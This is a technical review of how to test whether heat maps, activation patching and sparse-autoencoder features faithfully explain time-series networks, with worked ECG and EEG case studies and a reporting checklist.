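| Method 2: highest score on the artefact | 70% | 4% |

Method 1 finds the shortcut more often than Method 2, but it also highlights the artefact when the network ignores it, so its maps are no use for detecting shortcuts. Method 2 misses some cases but rarely gives a false alarm.

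Researchers can make the test more demanding by adding the artefact to only 60%, 80% or 95% of one class's training recordings. The networks should then rely on the artefact to different degrees, which step 3 measures, and a faithful map should give it a higher score when the network relies on it more. A method that detects a loud burst of hum may still miss subtler shortcuts, so the artefact should resemble a flaw that could plausibly occur in the real data.

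### Copying activations from one run to another

Editing the input shows that the model uses a feature, but not how. Researchers use activation patching to find which internal activations carry the feature's effect to the output. They run the model on a source recording and save its activations, then run it on a second recording and replace selected activations with the saved ones. If the output moves towards the source's output, the copied activations carry information that the model uses.

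*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the two directions of copying test different things. Copying activations from a "clean" run, in which the model behaves as intended, into a "corrupt" run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether they are necessary to maintain it. Parts of the network that resemble max(A, B) show up only in the sufficiency test, and parts that resemble A × B only in the necessity test, so an experiment in one direction can miss important parts.

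*Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) applies patching to a transformer that identifies which of nine speakers is pronouncing Japanese vowels. Each recording has 12 channels and 25 time steps. The network has three convolutional layers followed by three transformer layers with eight attention heads each. After training on 270 recordings, it reached 97.6% accuracy on 370 others.

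The experiment used a recording that the network classified correctly with near certainty and a misclassified recording of the same speaker. Activations from the correct run were then copied into the misclassified run by layer, by head, and by head and time step. A second pair of recordings, from another speaker, served as a check. The table shows the probability that the network assigned to the true speaker.

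| Activations copied | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.107 | 0.185 |
| All heads in the first transformer layer | about 1.00 | 0.855 |
| The most influential single head | 0.787 (head 6) | about 0.37 (head 3) |
| The most influential head at one time step | 0.234 (head 7, step 21) | – |

The first layer was important in both pairs. This may be partly because a change there passes through both later layers, whereas a change in the last layer affects only what follows it. The finding about head 6 did not replicate in the second pair, which pointed to head 3 instead.

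The effects of the patches were not additive. Copying head 6 one time step at a time gave gains that summed to 0.43, less than the 0.68 gain from copying the whole head. When the researchers added the strongest single-step patches one after another, the first five raised the probability to 0.540, but the sixth lowered it to 0.478. They attribute this to interactions between parts of the network.

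Kalnāre and colleagues also drew graphs with arrows from input time steps through heads to the output, but their experiment does not fully support these arrows. The convolutions have filters of 5, 3 and 3 steps, so each position summarises 9 time steps (1 + 4 + 2 + 2) before it reaches the transformer. Each head's output at a position is then a weighted mixture of all 25 positions. Patching step 21 therefore shows that the head's output at position 21 matters, but it does not show that the sound at step 21 does. The late positions may not contain any speech, since the researchers padded short recordings with zeros.

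### The choice of pair and metric

Patching can only find activations that reflect the difference between the two runs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates where a language model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian version locates where it represents the language.

Two recordings of one speaker differ in many ways, so Kalnāre and colleagues' patches transfer everything the selected part of the model computed about the correctly classified recording, without showing what was wrong with the misclassified one. Making a controlled edit to a single recording gives a much better pair. If the two runs use the same ECG with and without ST elevation, any activations that restore the prediction must carry information about the elevation or its consequences. Repeating the edit on a few dozen recordings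 would also show whether the same head matters each time.

The choice of metric can also change the conclusions. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the starting probability. In the first pair above, the gain in probability was about 0.89 for the whole layer and 0.68 for head 6, which makes the head look almost as important as the layer. In log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the head's gain is 3.4 and the layer's is at least 7, so the head accounts for less than half of the layer's gain.

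The same problem affects a result from Kalnāre and colleagues, who report that each of five heads in the first layer could raise the probability above 0.78 on its own. Those five gains sum to more than 3.3, compared with 0.89 for the layer. The heads may carry the same evidence, as in max(A, B), or they may contribute independently, with the layer's total limited because probabilities cannot exceed 1. The published figures are too rounded to distinguish the two explanations.

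Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers as a metric. But a patch that merely damages the model can look like a success on this metric by lowering the wrong answer's logit. They recommend computing several metrics and checking the individual logits.

Control patches help to rule out such damage. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a study of a language model, uses them to test whether any correct-looking activation would work and whether any changed state would have the same effect. For a time-series classifier, the equivalent controls are activations from an unrelated recording of the same class, activations from a recording of another class, and random values of the same size.

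*A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses such controls in an experiment on forecasters, which tests whether activations from a long history can help a model that is given only the last 96 steps. For each test series, the researchers average the difference between long-history and short-history activations over four independent source series, then add this average to the model's activations as it runs on the short history. Some sources follow the same known rule as the test series, and others follow the opposite rule. If the activations carry the rule, the two kinds of source should have different effects. For the main experiment, on the forecaster TimesFM 2.5, the researchers fixed the layer, positions and strength using separate development data, so they could not pick the most impressive patch afterwards.

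*time2time* (2025) replaces the mean and standard deviation of each activation over time with those from another series, but keeps each activation's pattern over time. This can test whether a forecaster responds to properties of a series that have no single location, such as its volatility, though the two statistics may encode several properties at once.

van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2026), in *Enforcing Interpretability using Concept Bottleneck Transformer Layers for Time Series*, provide a case in which the right answer was largely known beforehand. They trained a forecaster of electricity use so that one part of its second encoder layer represented the hour of the day, and removed the connection that would have let information bypass that layer's main computation. They then shifted the input timestamps by up to 23 hours, which made the forecasts worse. Copying only the hour-of-day activations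 from a run with the correct timestamps restored almost the original accuracy for every shift.

This is strong evidence that the timestamps affected the forecast through that part. It doesn't support the researchers' other conclusion, that the model uses the hour in no other encoder layer, because the next layer may use the patched part's output. Most networks have no such built-in bottleneck, so patching the right place in them may have a smaller effect.

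### Information that is present but unused

Some methods look for information in a network's activations without changing them. A common one, the linear probe, is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from the activations. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. TranSPAN's decoder, described in the previous section, also doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

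*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared probes with patching on an image transformer trained to count objects. In the last layers, probes could read the total count from the activations at an object's position with more than 90% accuracy, yet patching those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the same positions, but patching them could change the answer from 1 to 2. The pattern was the same in 20 pairs of images. This evidence comes from one image model, but one counterexample is enough to show that a successful probe does not establish causal use.

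### Sparse autoencoders

Individual activations are often hard to interpret because a network can represent more features than it has activations, by letting the features overlap. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the features again. It rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_j z_j\,v_j$$

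Most of the strengths z are zero for any given input. Researchers look at the inputs that give a feature a high strength and then give the feature a name, such as "upward level shift". To test whether the model uses the feature, they set its strength to zero or amplify it, rebuild the activations and run the rest of the model on them.

Without this last step, a feature is only descriptive. Kalnāre and colleagues found a feature that responded most strongly to a particular speaker, when three channels peaked together and a fourth dipped. They suggested a way to test its effect but did not run the test.

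Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, intervened on Chronos-T5-Large, a pretrained forecaster with 710 million parameters. He trained autoencoders with 8,192 features on six parts of the model and removed features one at a time from three encoder layers. All 392 removals increased the forecast error. The largest increase, 38.61, came from a feature in the middle of the encoder, where many features had the label "upward level shift". Mishra concludes that every tested feature is causally relevant and that the model relies on detecting abrupt changes.

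Other results in the paper cast doubt on this. In the last encoder layer, removing any one of 200 features increased the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. Yet removing up to 200 features together left the error flat, at 3.59 and then 3.58. Such uniformity would be surprising if each feature had a real effect of its own.

A simpler explanation is that the autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly. If the altered run included this reconstruction error and the original run did not, every removal would appear harmful, even that of a feature that does nothing. The paper does not specify whether the original run passed through the autoencoder. Ruling this out requires a control run with the autoencoder in place and no feature removed.

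Mishra reports that level-shift features are common in the middle layer and that removing some features there has large effects. The conclusion about abrupt changes also needs evidence that the features with large effects are the level-shift ones, which Mishra does not report.

*Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) found much smaller effects in a one-layer PatchTST, a transformer trained separately for each forecasting benchmark. Enlarging the dictionary from half to four times the number of activations changed the forecasting error by 0.214% on average. Amplifying the ten most active features fivefold moved the forecasts by 0.031 on average and 0.061 at most, in units of the standardised data. Yıldırım concludes that these benchmarks can be forecast well without strong superposition.

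The evidence for that conclusion is reasonable for this small network, although the paper's closing section overstates it by describing the large dictionaries as mostly inactive. The traffic dataset was the only one where more than half of the features were inactive, and then only at three of the four forecast lengths. On the other seven datasets, at most 7% were inactive. The small shifts are also hard to judge without a comparison. Moving the activations just as far in random directions would show whether 0.031 is small for any change of that size or only for these features. The most active features also may not be the most influential.

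We can infer little about forecasters in general from the difference between the two studies. Mishra removed features from a large pretrained model and measured the error, while Yıldırım amplified features in a tiny one and measured how the forecast moved.

### Concepts as explanations for doctors

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the heat map with a short list of clinical concepts. The networks predict outcomes such as death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive-care data with more than 130 variables. Each of the 1,280 learned concepts combines a few variables with up to four time windows. A separate selector picks the concepts that drive a given prediction.

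The test was to replace the highest-scored measurements with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable and record how much the prediction changed. The table shows the average change for five networks. A larger change is better, and temporal saliency rescaling (TSR) was the strongest competing method for all five.

| Network | Concepts | TSR | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete transformer | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.002 |
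| The same, pretrained | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.007 |

The concepts did best on four networks but far worse than TSR on STraTS. Yeo and colleagues explain that STraTS mixes the variables in a way their method cannot separate. When they removed whole concepts inside the network, predictions got steadily worse, and they got worse by more when the concepts were removed in order of importance than in random order. That comparison is better evidence of causal use than removing single concepts, because both orders involve the same autoencoder and the same kind of damage.

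In further experiments, removing the restriction to a few variables per concept lowered the score by 58 to 75%, while removing the time windows hardly changed it. The windows make the concepts easier to read, but the test provides little evidence that the network depends on those particular periods. Doctors preferred written explanations based on the concepts to explanations based on integrated gradients, but a further check suggested that much of the advantage in such comparisons came from the concepts' names. A language model wrote those names, so the preference mostly reflects how plausible the explanations seem.

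An autoencoder can also work on the recordings themselves, which makes it a tool for controlled edits. In Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, the encoder turns a series into a few active concepts and a decoder turns them back into a series. Changing one concept produces an edited series, and the model's response measures that concept's causal effect:

$$\text{effect}_k=\mathbb E\big[F(x)\mid do(c_k=c'_k)\big]-\mathbb E\big[F(x)\mid do(c_k=c_k)\big]$$

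Here *do* means that the researcher sets the concept c to the given value instead of waiting for it to occur. Oublal and colleagues prove that the method ranks two concepts correctly if its errors are small enough compared with the difference between the concepts' true effects. If the true effects are 0.30 and 0.20, errors below 0.05 in each guarantee the right order. Nobody knows the true effects for real recordings, so nobody can check whether the errors are that small. A synthetic dataset with known edits would make this possible.

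Their definition of faithfulness is also weaker than the one used so far, because it only requires that someone can predict the model's output from the explanation. A full description of the ECG would meet that condition, even if the model used only the ST segment. The effect of changing each concept is therefore more informative than how well all the concepts together reproduce the output.

A final objection applies to every feature that researchers find by inspecting activations. According to Yıldırım's summary, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoders can extract features that seem interpretable even from untrained language models. Such features may reflect patterns in the data. This is easy to imagine in time series, because even a random filter responds more strongly to a level shift than to a flat line.

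Yıldırım responds by measuring effects on the forecast instead of interpretability. This helps, but changing the activations of an untrained network also changes its output. Loss of accuracy is a better measure because an untrained network has no skill to lose. Researchers should also train a second autoencoder on a copy of the network with random weights and label its features by the same procedure. If 60% of the trained network's features get a label and 55% of the random network's do, the labels mostly describe the data.

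## Running the tests in order, with cases from heart and brain recordings

The tests in the previous sections work best in order of effort, starting with the easiest, because a map that fails early doesn't need the later tests. Randomising the weights takes only a few extra maps per recording, and a removal test takes about 40 calls to the network for each replacement value. Planted features require training new networks, and editing a named feature requires someone who knows the signal well.

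### Six steps and what ends each one

| Step | Control | Stop if | Claim after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the output, the feature and the expected direction of its effect | a rival explanation, such as signal height or a known artefact | no result could contradict the claim | none yet |
| 2. Fix the method, reference input, scaling, colours and choice of recordings | a random map and a map of the signal's absolute values, drawn the same way | the real map looks like either control | the picture shows the scores fairly |
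| 3. Randomise the weights | maps from networks retrained with other seeds | the map changes no more than it does between seeds | the map depends on what the network learned |
| 4. Remove points with several replacement values, class by class | random and signal-height rankings | the map does not beat both for the class in question | the output depends more on the highlighted points than on the others |
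| 5. Plant features like the expected one | a check that the new network uses the planted feature | the method misses a feature that the network uses | the method can find this kind of evidence |
| 6. Edit the feature in real recordings | edits of the same size elsewhere and to other properties | the output does not move as predicted, or the controls move it as much | the network uses this feature |

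A failure at steps 2 to 5 counts against the explanation method, not the network. The usual response is to choose another method and restart at step 2.

A method can appear to find the right wave by copying the ECG curve. The signal-height map in steps 2 and 4 catches this failure, which random scores miss. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) used both controls when comparing 13 gradient-based methods on four ECG networks. For right bundle branch block, a random map placed 31.9% of its score in the QRS region, while a map copied from the ECG placed 60.7% there.

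*Signal or noise?* shows how much the seed comparison in step 3 can matter. Across ten networks for each of nine ECG diagnoses, maps from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.82 for SmoothGrad but only 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM.

Someone who only wants to know whether a network uses ST elevation can go straight from step 1 to step 6, since the edit does not need a heat map. Steps 2 to 5 matter when people will use the map itself, for example when doctors see one with every prediction or researchers search the maps for features nobody had thought of.

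Most published procedures lack stopping rules. Löffler and colleagues recommend checking sanity and faithfulness first, and Höllig and colleagues list faithfulness and robustness among the requirements for a good explanation. *Signal or noise?* reports results for agreement between methods, consistency across seeds, randomisation and removal side by side, and these results conflict. SmoothGrad, which did best in the removal test described earlier, was also the most consistent across seeds. But in the one network used for the randomisation test, its maps still correlated with the originals after every layer had been given random weights. Grad-CAM did worst in the removal test, but its maps no longer correlated with the originals after randomisation.

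Under the rules in the table, SmoothGrad could continue if the remaining correlation were far below 0.82. Its map should then appear beside the map from the untrained network, because part of the pattern does not come from training. Grad-CAM would stop at step 4, unless a test that overwrites whole blocks gave a better result.

### Choosing a method for one dataset

Nobody has found an explanation method that works best on every dataset, so some researchers rank the methods separately for each one. *Robust Evaluation of Attribution Methods for Explainable Time Series Classification* (Nguyen, 2025) presents a framework for this called AMEE. It overwrites the points each method highlights, using several replacement strategies, and measures how much accuracy is lost by a group of independent classifiers, called referees. It then ranks the methods by a standardised score called Explanation Power.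 The score agreed well with the known answer on synthetic data and with experts on selected real datasets.

AMEE has the same limit as ROAR because its referees are different models from the network being explained. A high score is evidence that the highlighted points carry information about the label, but it doesn't show that the network uses them. The choice of map for a particular network should rest on that network's own removal results.

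The top-ranked method may also be useless. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) applied AMEE to movement recordings after joining all their channels end to end. On one dataset, a version of SHAP ranked first but scored close to a random explanation. Some method always ranks first, so the ranking has to include a random map for comparison.

Researchers also commonly choose an explanation method because it did best in someone else's comparison. *Response coupling with an auxiliary neural signal for enhancing brain signal detection* used DeepLIFT and a form of LRP because earlier work had found them best for EEG (electroencephalography, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp). This is a sensible way to narrow the options, but the best method in the tests by Šimić and colleagues changed with the dataset, so the chosen method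 still has to pass the tests on the new network.

Trying many methods makes it more likely that a useless one will pass by chance. If a useless method has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of 12 independent useless methods passes is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Researchers should therefore choose the method on one set of recordings and report its results on another.

Software exists for most of the steps. *Signal or noise?* used the Captum package for all 12 of its methods, though under Python 3.8, which stopped receiving security updates in 2024. The published article still has a placeholder where the link to its code should be. Chaudhari and colleagues used version 1.0.9 of iNNvestigate. Baer released xaitimesynth for planted features in 2026, and the same year Gumpfer and colleagues published code that accepts any model, explanation method and set of expected regions.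 XTSC-Bench, the benchmark tool from Höllig and colleagues, dates from 2023.

A package may not work with current libraries even if a recent paper uses it. Users can check the date of its last release and run it on a model whose scores are known, such as the earlier one that outputs the lower of two readings.

### An arrhythmia classifier, step by step

In *Integration of Machine Learning Techniques in ECG-Based Multiclass Arrhythmia Classification*, Fatima, Abadian and colleagues (2026) ran several of these tests on one network. The network sorts single heartbeats from the MIT-BIH database, a standard collection of ECGs, into five classes with a reported accuracy of 98.51%. Each beat is a window of 187 samples, or 519 ms, centred on the R-peak. The heat maps assigned 61.4% of the importance to the QRS complex, 19.7% to the P wave, 14.2% to the T wave and 4.7% to the rest.

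| Step | What the study did | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | compared the maps with how cardiologists read an ECG | which feature matters, and in which direction |
| Display | averaged normalised scores over correctly classified beats | the maps of misclassified beats |
| Randomisation | rank correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.18 | similarity between seeds; whether the scores kept their signs |
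| Removal | removing the top 20% of points cut confidence by 42.6%, against 12.4% for a random map | replacement value, results by class, signal-height control |
| Planted features | – | whole step |
| Edit of a named feature | – | whole step |

The study also compares each region's share with a random share of 25%, as if the four regions were equally long. By its own figures, the QRS complex lasts 29 to 43 samples, so random scores would give it only 16 to 23%. Its 61.4% share is therefore further above chance than the 25% baseline suggests. The P wave lasts 36 to 43 samples, or 19 to 23% of the window, so its 19.7% share is within the range random scores would give.

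The T wave's share is harder to interpret because the window ends 261 ms after the R-peak. The study lists a typical QT interval, from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, of 360 to 440 ms. If the R-peak is in the middle of the QRS complex, the T wave ends about 300 to 400 ms after the R-peak, so the network doesn't receive the whole T wave of a typical beat.

Could the height of the QRS complex alone explain its share? Take a made-up beat with the following waves:

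- The QRS complex is a triangle 1 mV high and 36 samples wide, with an area of 18.
- The P wave is an arch 0.15 mV high and 40 samples wide, with an area of 3.8.
- The visible part of the T wave rises to 0.3 mV over 30 samples, with an area of 5.7.

A map that copies the signal's height, without using any network, gives the QRS complex 18/27.5, or 65%, of its total. Gumpfer and colleagues' figures of 60.7% for right and 46.5% for left bundle branch block are consistent with this, although their QRS region covers more of the beat. Integrated gradients, one of the two methods Fatima and colleagues used, also tends to follow the signal's height. In Gumpfer and colleagues' comparison of 13 methods, the size of its scores had the highest average rank correlation with the size of the signal, at 0.69.

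Signal height could therefore account for the 61.4%, but two results suggest that the maps do not simply copy the ECG. A copy would not change when the weights are randomized, but the correlation fell to 0.18. In the made-up beat, a copy would also give the T wave a larger share than the P wave, which is the opposite of the published order. Computing the same share for a map of signal height on the same beats would show how much of the 61.4% needs another explanation.

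The removal test has the same gap. It removes 20% of the 187 samples, or 37, which is about the length of the QRS complex. If a map marks this complex, the test removes most of it in one piece, while a random map leads to the removal of scattered points and leaves the outline intact. Ranking points by signal height would remove much the same points as the real map. The fall of 42.6% is therefore good evidence that the network needs something in the highlighted region, but it does not show that the map locates it better than signal height does.

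The average may also hide a failure on the arrhythmias, because normal beats make up 9,059 of the 10,945 test beats, or 83%. If confidence fell by 50% for normal beats and by 7% for all others, the average would still be 42.6%.

Results can differ just as much between correct and incorrect predictions. In *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026), an ECG study of people with epilepsy, the median faithfulness score under guided backpropagation was 0.698 for at-risk beats that the network detected and −0.092 for those it missed. Maps from a network given the ECG in colour scored higher for faithfulness than maps from one given it in monochrome, but the colour network had also detected 85 of 125 at-risk beats, against 23 for the monochrome network. On the 20 beats that both classified correctly, the advantage disappeared.

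Fatima and colleagues' network also has four inputs about the time between heartbeats, which a heat map over the beat cannot show: the intervals before and after the current beat, the local average interval, and the ratio of the preceding interval to that average. The published shares add up to 100% without these inputs. Omitting them matters most for supraventricular ectopic beats, which arrive early and often look normal. Giving a normal beat the intervals of an early one would show how much the network relies on timing.

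Edits could also test the width of the QRS complex separately from its height. Beats that start in the ventricles typically have a wide QRS complex. If widening a normal QRS complex at constant height raises the ventricular score, but making it taller at constant width does not, the network uses width.

The accuracy needs checking before any of this. The article lists 22 recordings for training and 22 for testing, so roughly half of the 110,000 beats should be in the test set, yet the results cover only a tenth of them. If the same patients contributed beats to both sets, the network could partly recognise the patient, and its map might still highlight the QRS complex.

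As published, the tests support the claims that the maps depend on the learned weights and that the highlighted points matter more to the network than random ones. The further conclusion, that the maps match how cardiologists read an ECG, is about plausibility.

### Brain activity before the stimulus

Some experiments have a built-in control. In *Classification of Targets and Distractors in an Audiovisual Attention Task*, Mortier, Turkeš and colleagues (2023) showed 42 people a sequence of digits, some to remember and some to ignore. A convolutional network then classified each digit as one kind or the other from the EEG. Each input ran from 0.2 seconds before the digit to 1 second after it. Brain activity before the digit cannot be a response to it, so a faithful map should normally be blank for that period.

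Gradient maps were strongest over the back of the head 200 to 300 ms after the digit, where the researchers expected a response linked to attention. Gradients were close to zero at −0.2 seconds, but this is weaker support for the maps than it seems because that step is at the edge of the input. The network's first filters span 25 time steps. If the software pads the ends with zeros, the first step falls within only 13 filter positions, compared with 25 for a step in the middle, which could make its gradient smaller regardless of what the network learned. A fairer control would compare the average gradient over all ten steps before the digit with the same average for an untrained network.

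Activity before the digit can also be a legitimate input. A network may subtract it as a reference level, like the noise channel in the earlier example. In two of the four conditions, the digits to remember came exactly 1.25 seconds apart, so people could anticipate them. The conditions without a rhythm are therefore the cleaner control. Replacing the first 0.2 seconds of a trial with the same segment from another trial of the same person would directly test whether the network uses that segment.

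Mortier and colleagues ruled out one shortcut without using a heat map. In two conditions, a tone accompanied every digit to remember, so the network might have learned to detect the tone. A perfect tone detector that called everything else a distractor would be right about 75% of the time, close to the network's 76%. But it would score 100% in the conditions with tones and 50% in those without, whereas the network scored 81% and 77% with tones and 74% and 71% without.

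The network may also partly detect a response to contrast, because the digits to remember were black and the others dark grey. Such a response could also appear at the back of the head. Repeating the experiment with the shades swapped would separate the effect of contrast from that of attention.

The maps also lack a randomisation test, which matters because Mortier and colleagues used the plain gradient. In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) compared 12 methods on simulated EEG with known features. Several, including the plain gradient, were unreliable when the weights or labels were random. In *Signal or noise?*, gradient maps of ECGs likewise kept some correlation with the original maps after full randomisation.

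### A shortcut that the maps exposed

In many brain-computer interface experiments, an arrow cues people to imagine moving their left or right hand, and a network has to identify the hand from the EEG. Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026) suspected that networks might instead recognise the brain's response to the arrow. In *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, they used two public datasets, with 85 and 54 people, and trained each model on two windows of equal length. One started when the arrow appeared and the other half a second later.

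Including the half second when the arrow appeared significantly improved the accuracy of both deep networks, one convolutional and one a pretrained transformer. Their maps highlighted early activity towards the back of the head, most likely the response to seeing the arrow. Without that half second, activity linked to movement became more prominent. A simpler method, which uses only average signal power over the window, hardly changed in accuracy and relied on the motor cortex in both cases. Using the response to the arrow would not help in everyday life, where no arrow tells people what to imagine.

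The maps and the change of window support each other, but the comparison involves retrained networks. A more direct test would keep the network trained with the arrow and swap the first half second between left-hand and right-hand trials. If the predictions follow the swapped half second, the network relies on it.

In both EEG studies, the maps highlighted the back of the head shortly after something appeared on a screen. Mortier and colleagues took this as a sign that their network had learned the task, while Trocellier and colleagues took it as a sign of bias. Both readings are reasonable because the two networks were supposed to detect different things.

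Sometimes knowing the task doesn't settle whether a feature is a shortcut. In *Diagnostic and prognostic EEG analysis of critically ill patients*, Jonas, Müller and colleagues (2022) trained a network on EEGs of 358 people with impaired consciousness. In the Grad-CAM heat maps, eye blinks appeared as evidence for a good outcome and muscle activity usually as evidence for a bad one. Neither is brain activity, so both are shortcuts if the network is meant to use only brain activity. But patients who blink may be closer to waking, in which case blinks would predict recovery in other hospitals too. Removing the blinks from the recordings would show how much the predictions depend on them.

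### What expert agreement can hide

Experts can recognise a map that makes no medical sense, as the arrow experiment shows. Their approval is less informative, because a shortcut may lie in the region where they expect evidence. Suppose one hospital has sicker patients and older ECG machines that smooth the signal, which makes the QRS complex lower and wider. A network that recognises the machine would produce maps centred on the QRS complex, and a cardiologist would probably approve of them.

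A method that does well on one diagnosis can also do badly on another. In Gumpfer and colleagues' comparison, a common form of LRP placed 97.0% and 93.9% of its score in the QRS region for the two bundle branch blocks, where two cardiologists had marked the evidence. For ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, the cardiologists had marked the low ST segment, but the same method placed only 4.6% of its score there, compared with 38.1% for a random map. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random for at least one diagnosis, so a method's lowest result across diagnoses is more useful than its average.

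A variant that multiplies by the sign of the signal instead of its value placed 63.8% in the ST segment. Gumpfer and colleagues argue that methods which disagree on the same network cannot all track it equally well. But the two versions measure different things, since the variant ignores the value's size, and in a linear model both follow exactly from the weights. The variant's maps are more plausible, which is all that Gumpfer and colleagues claim for them.

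Training can also directly produce agreement with experts. *IECG* (2026) found that ECG foundation models, which learn from large collections of recordings, located abnormalities with an AUROC of only 50 to 61%, where 50% is chance. The paper's own model did better, but its training supervises where its attention falls. Once a model has learned to highlight the expected regions, that agreement is no longer independent evidence about what the model uses.

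The few results on expert readers are modest. *Signal or noise?* cites a study in which clinicians rated the helpfulness of maps for detecting heart attacks at an average of 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3. Jonas and colleagues often could not find anything in the EEG that explained the Grad-CAM result. They also examined segments for which the network had confidently predicted a good outcome. The patterns in 19 EEGs where it was wrong closely resembled those in 68 where it was right, so recognising a familiar pattern would not have exposed the errors.

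A reader study could be more informative if it mixed real maps with random maps, signal-height maps and maps from a network with a known shortcut, without telling readers which was which. If readers rate a signal-height map as highly as the real one, their approval of the real map is not evidence about the network. Asking readers to predict how an edit would change the output would test whether the map helps them understand the model.

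### Reporting checklist

A paper that uses heat maps as evidence should report:

- the claim in one sentence, and whether the researchers wrote it down before seeing the maps
- the software version, the method's settings and the reference input
- how the researchers chose the recordings, and how many of them the network misclassified
- any inputs that the map leaves out, such as age or the time between heartbeats
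- the similarity of maps after full randomisation, next to the similarity between seeds
- removal results for each class and replacement value, separately for correct and incorrect predictions, with random and signal-height controls
- the result on planted features, with evidence that the network used them
- each edit of a named feature, with its controls, including edits that had no effect
- who judged the maps, and whether they knew the prediction and the correct diagnosis
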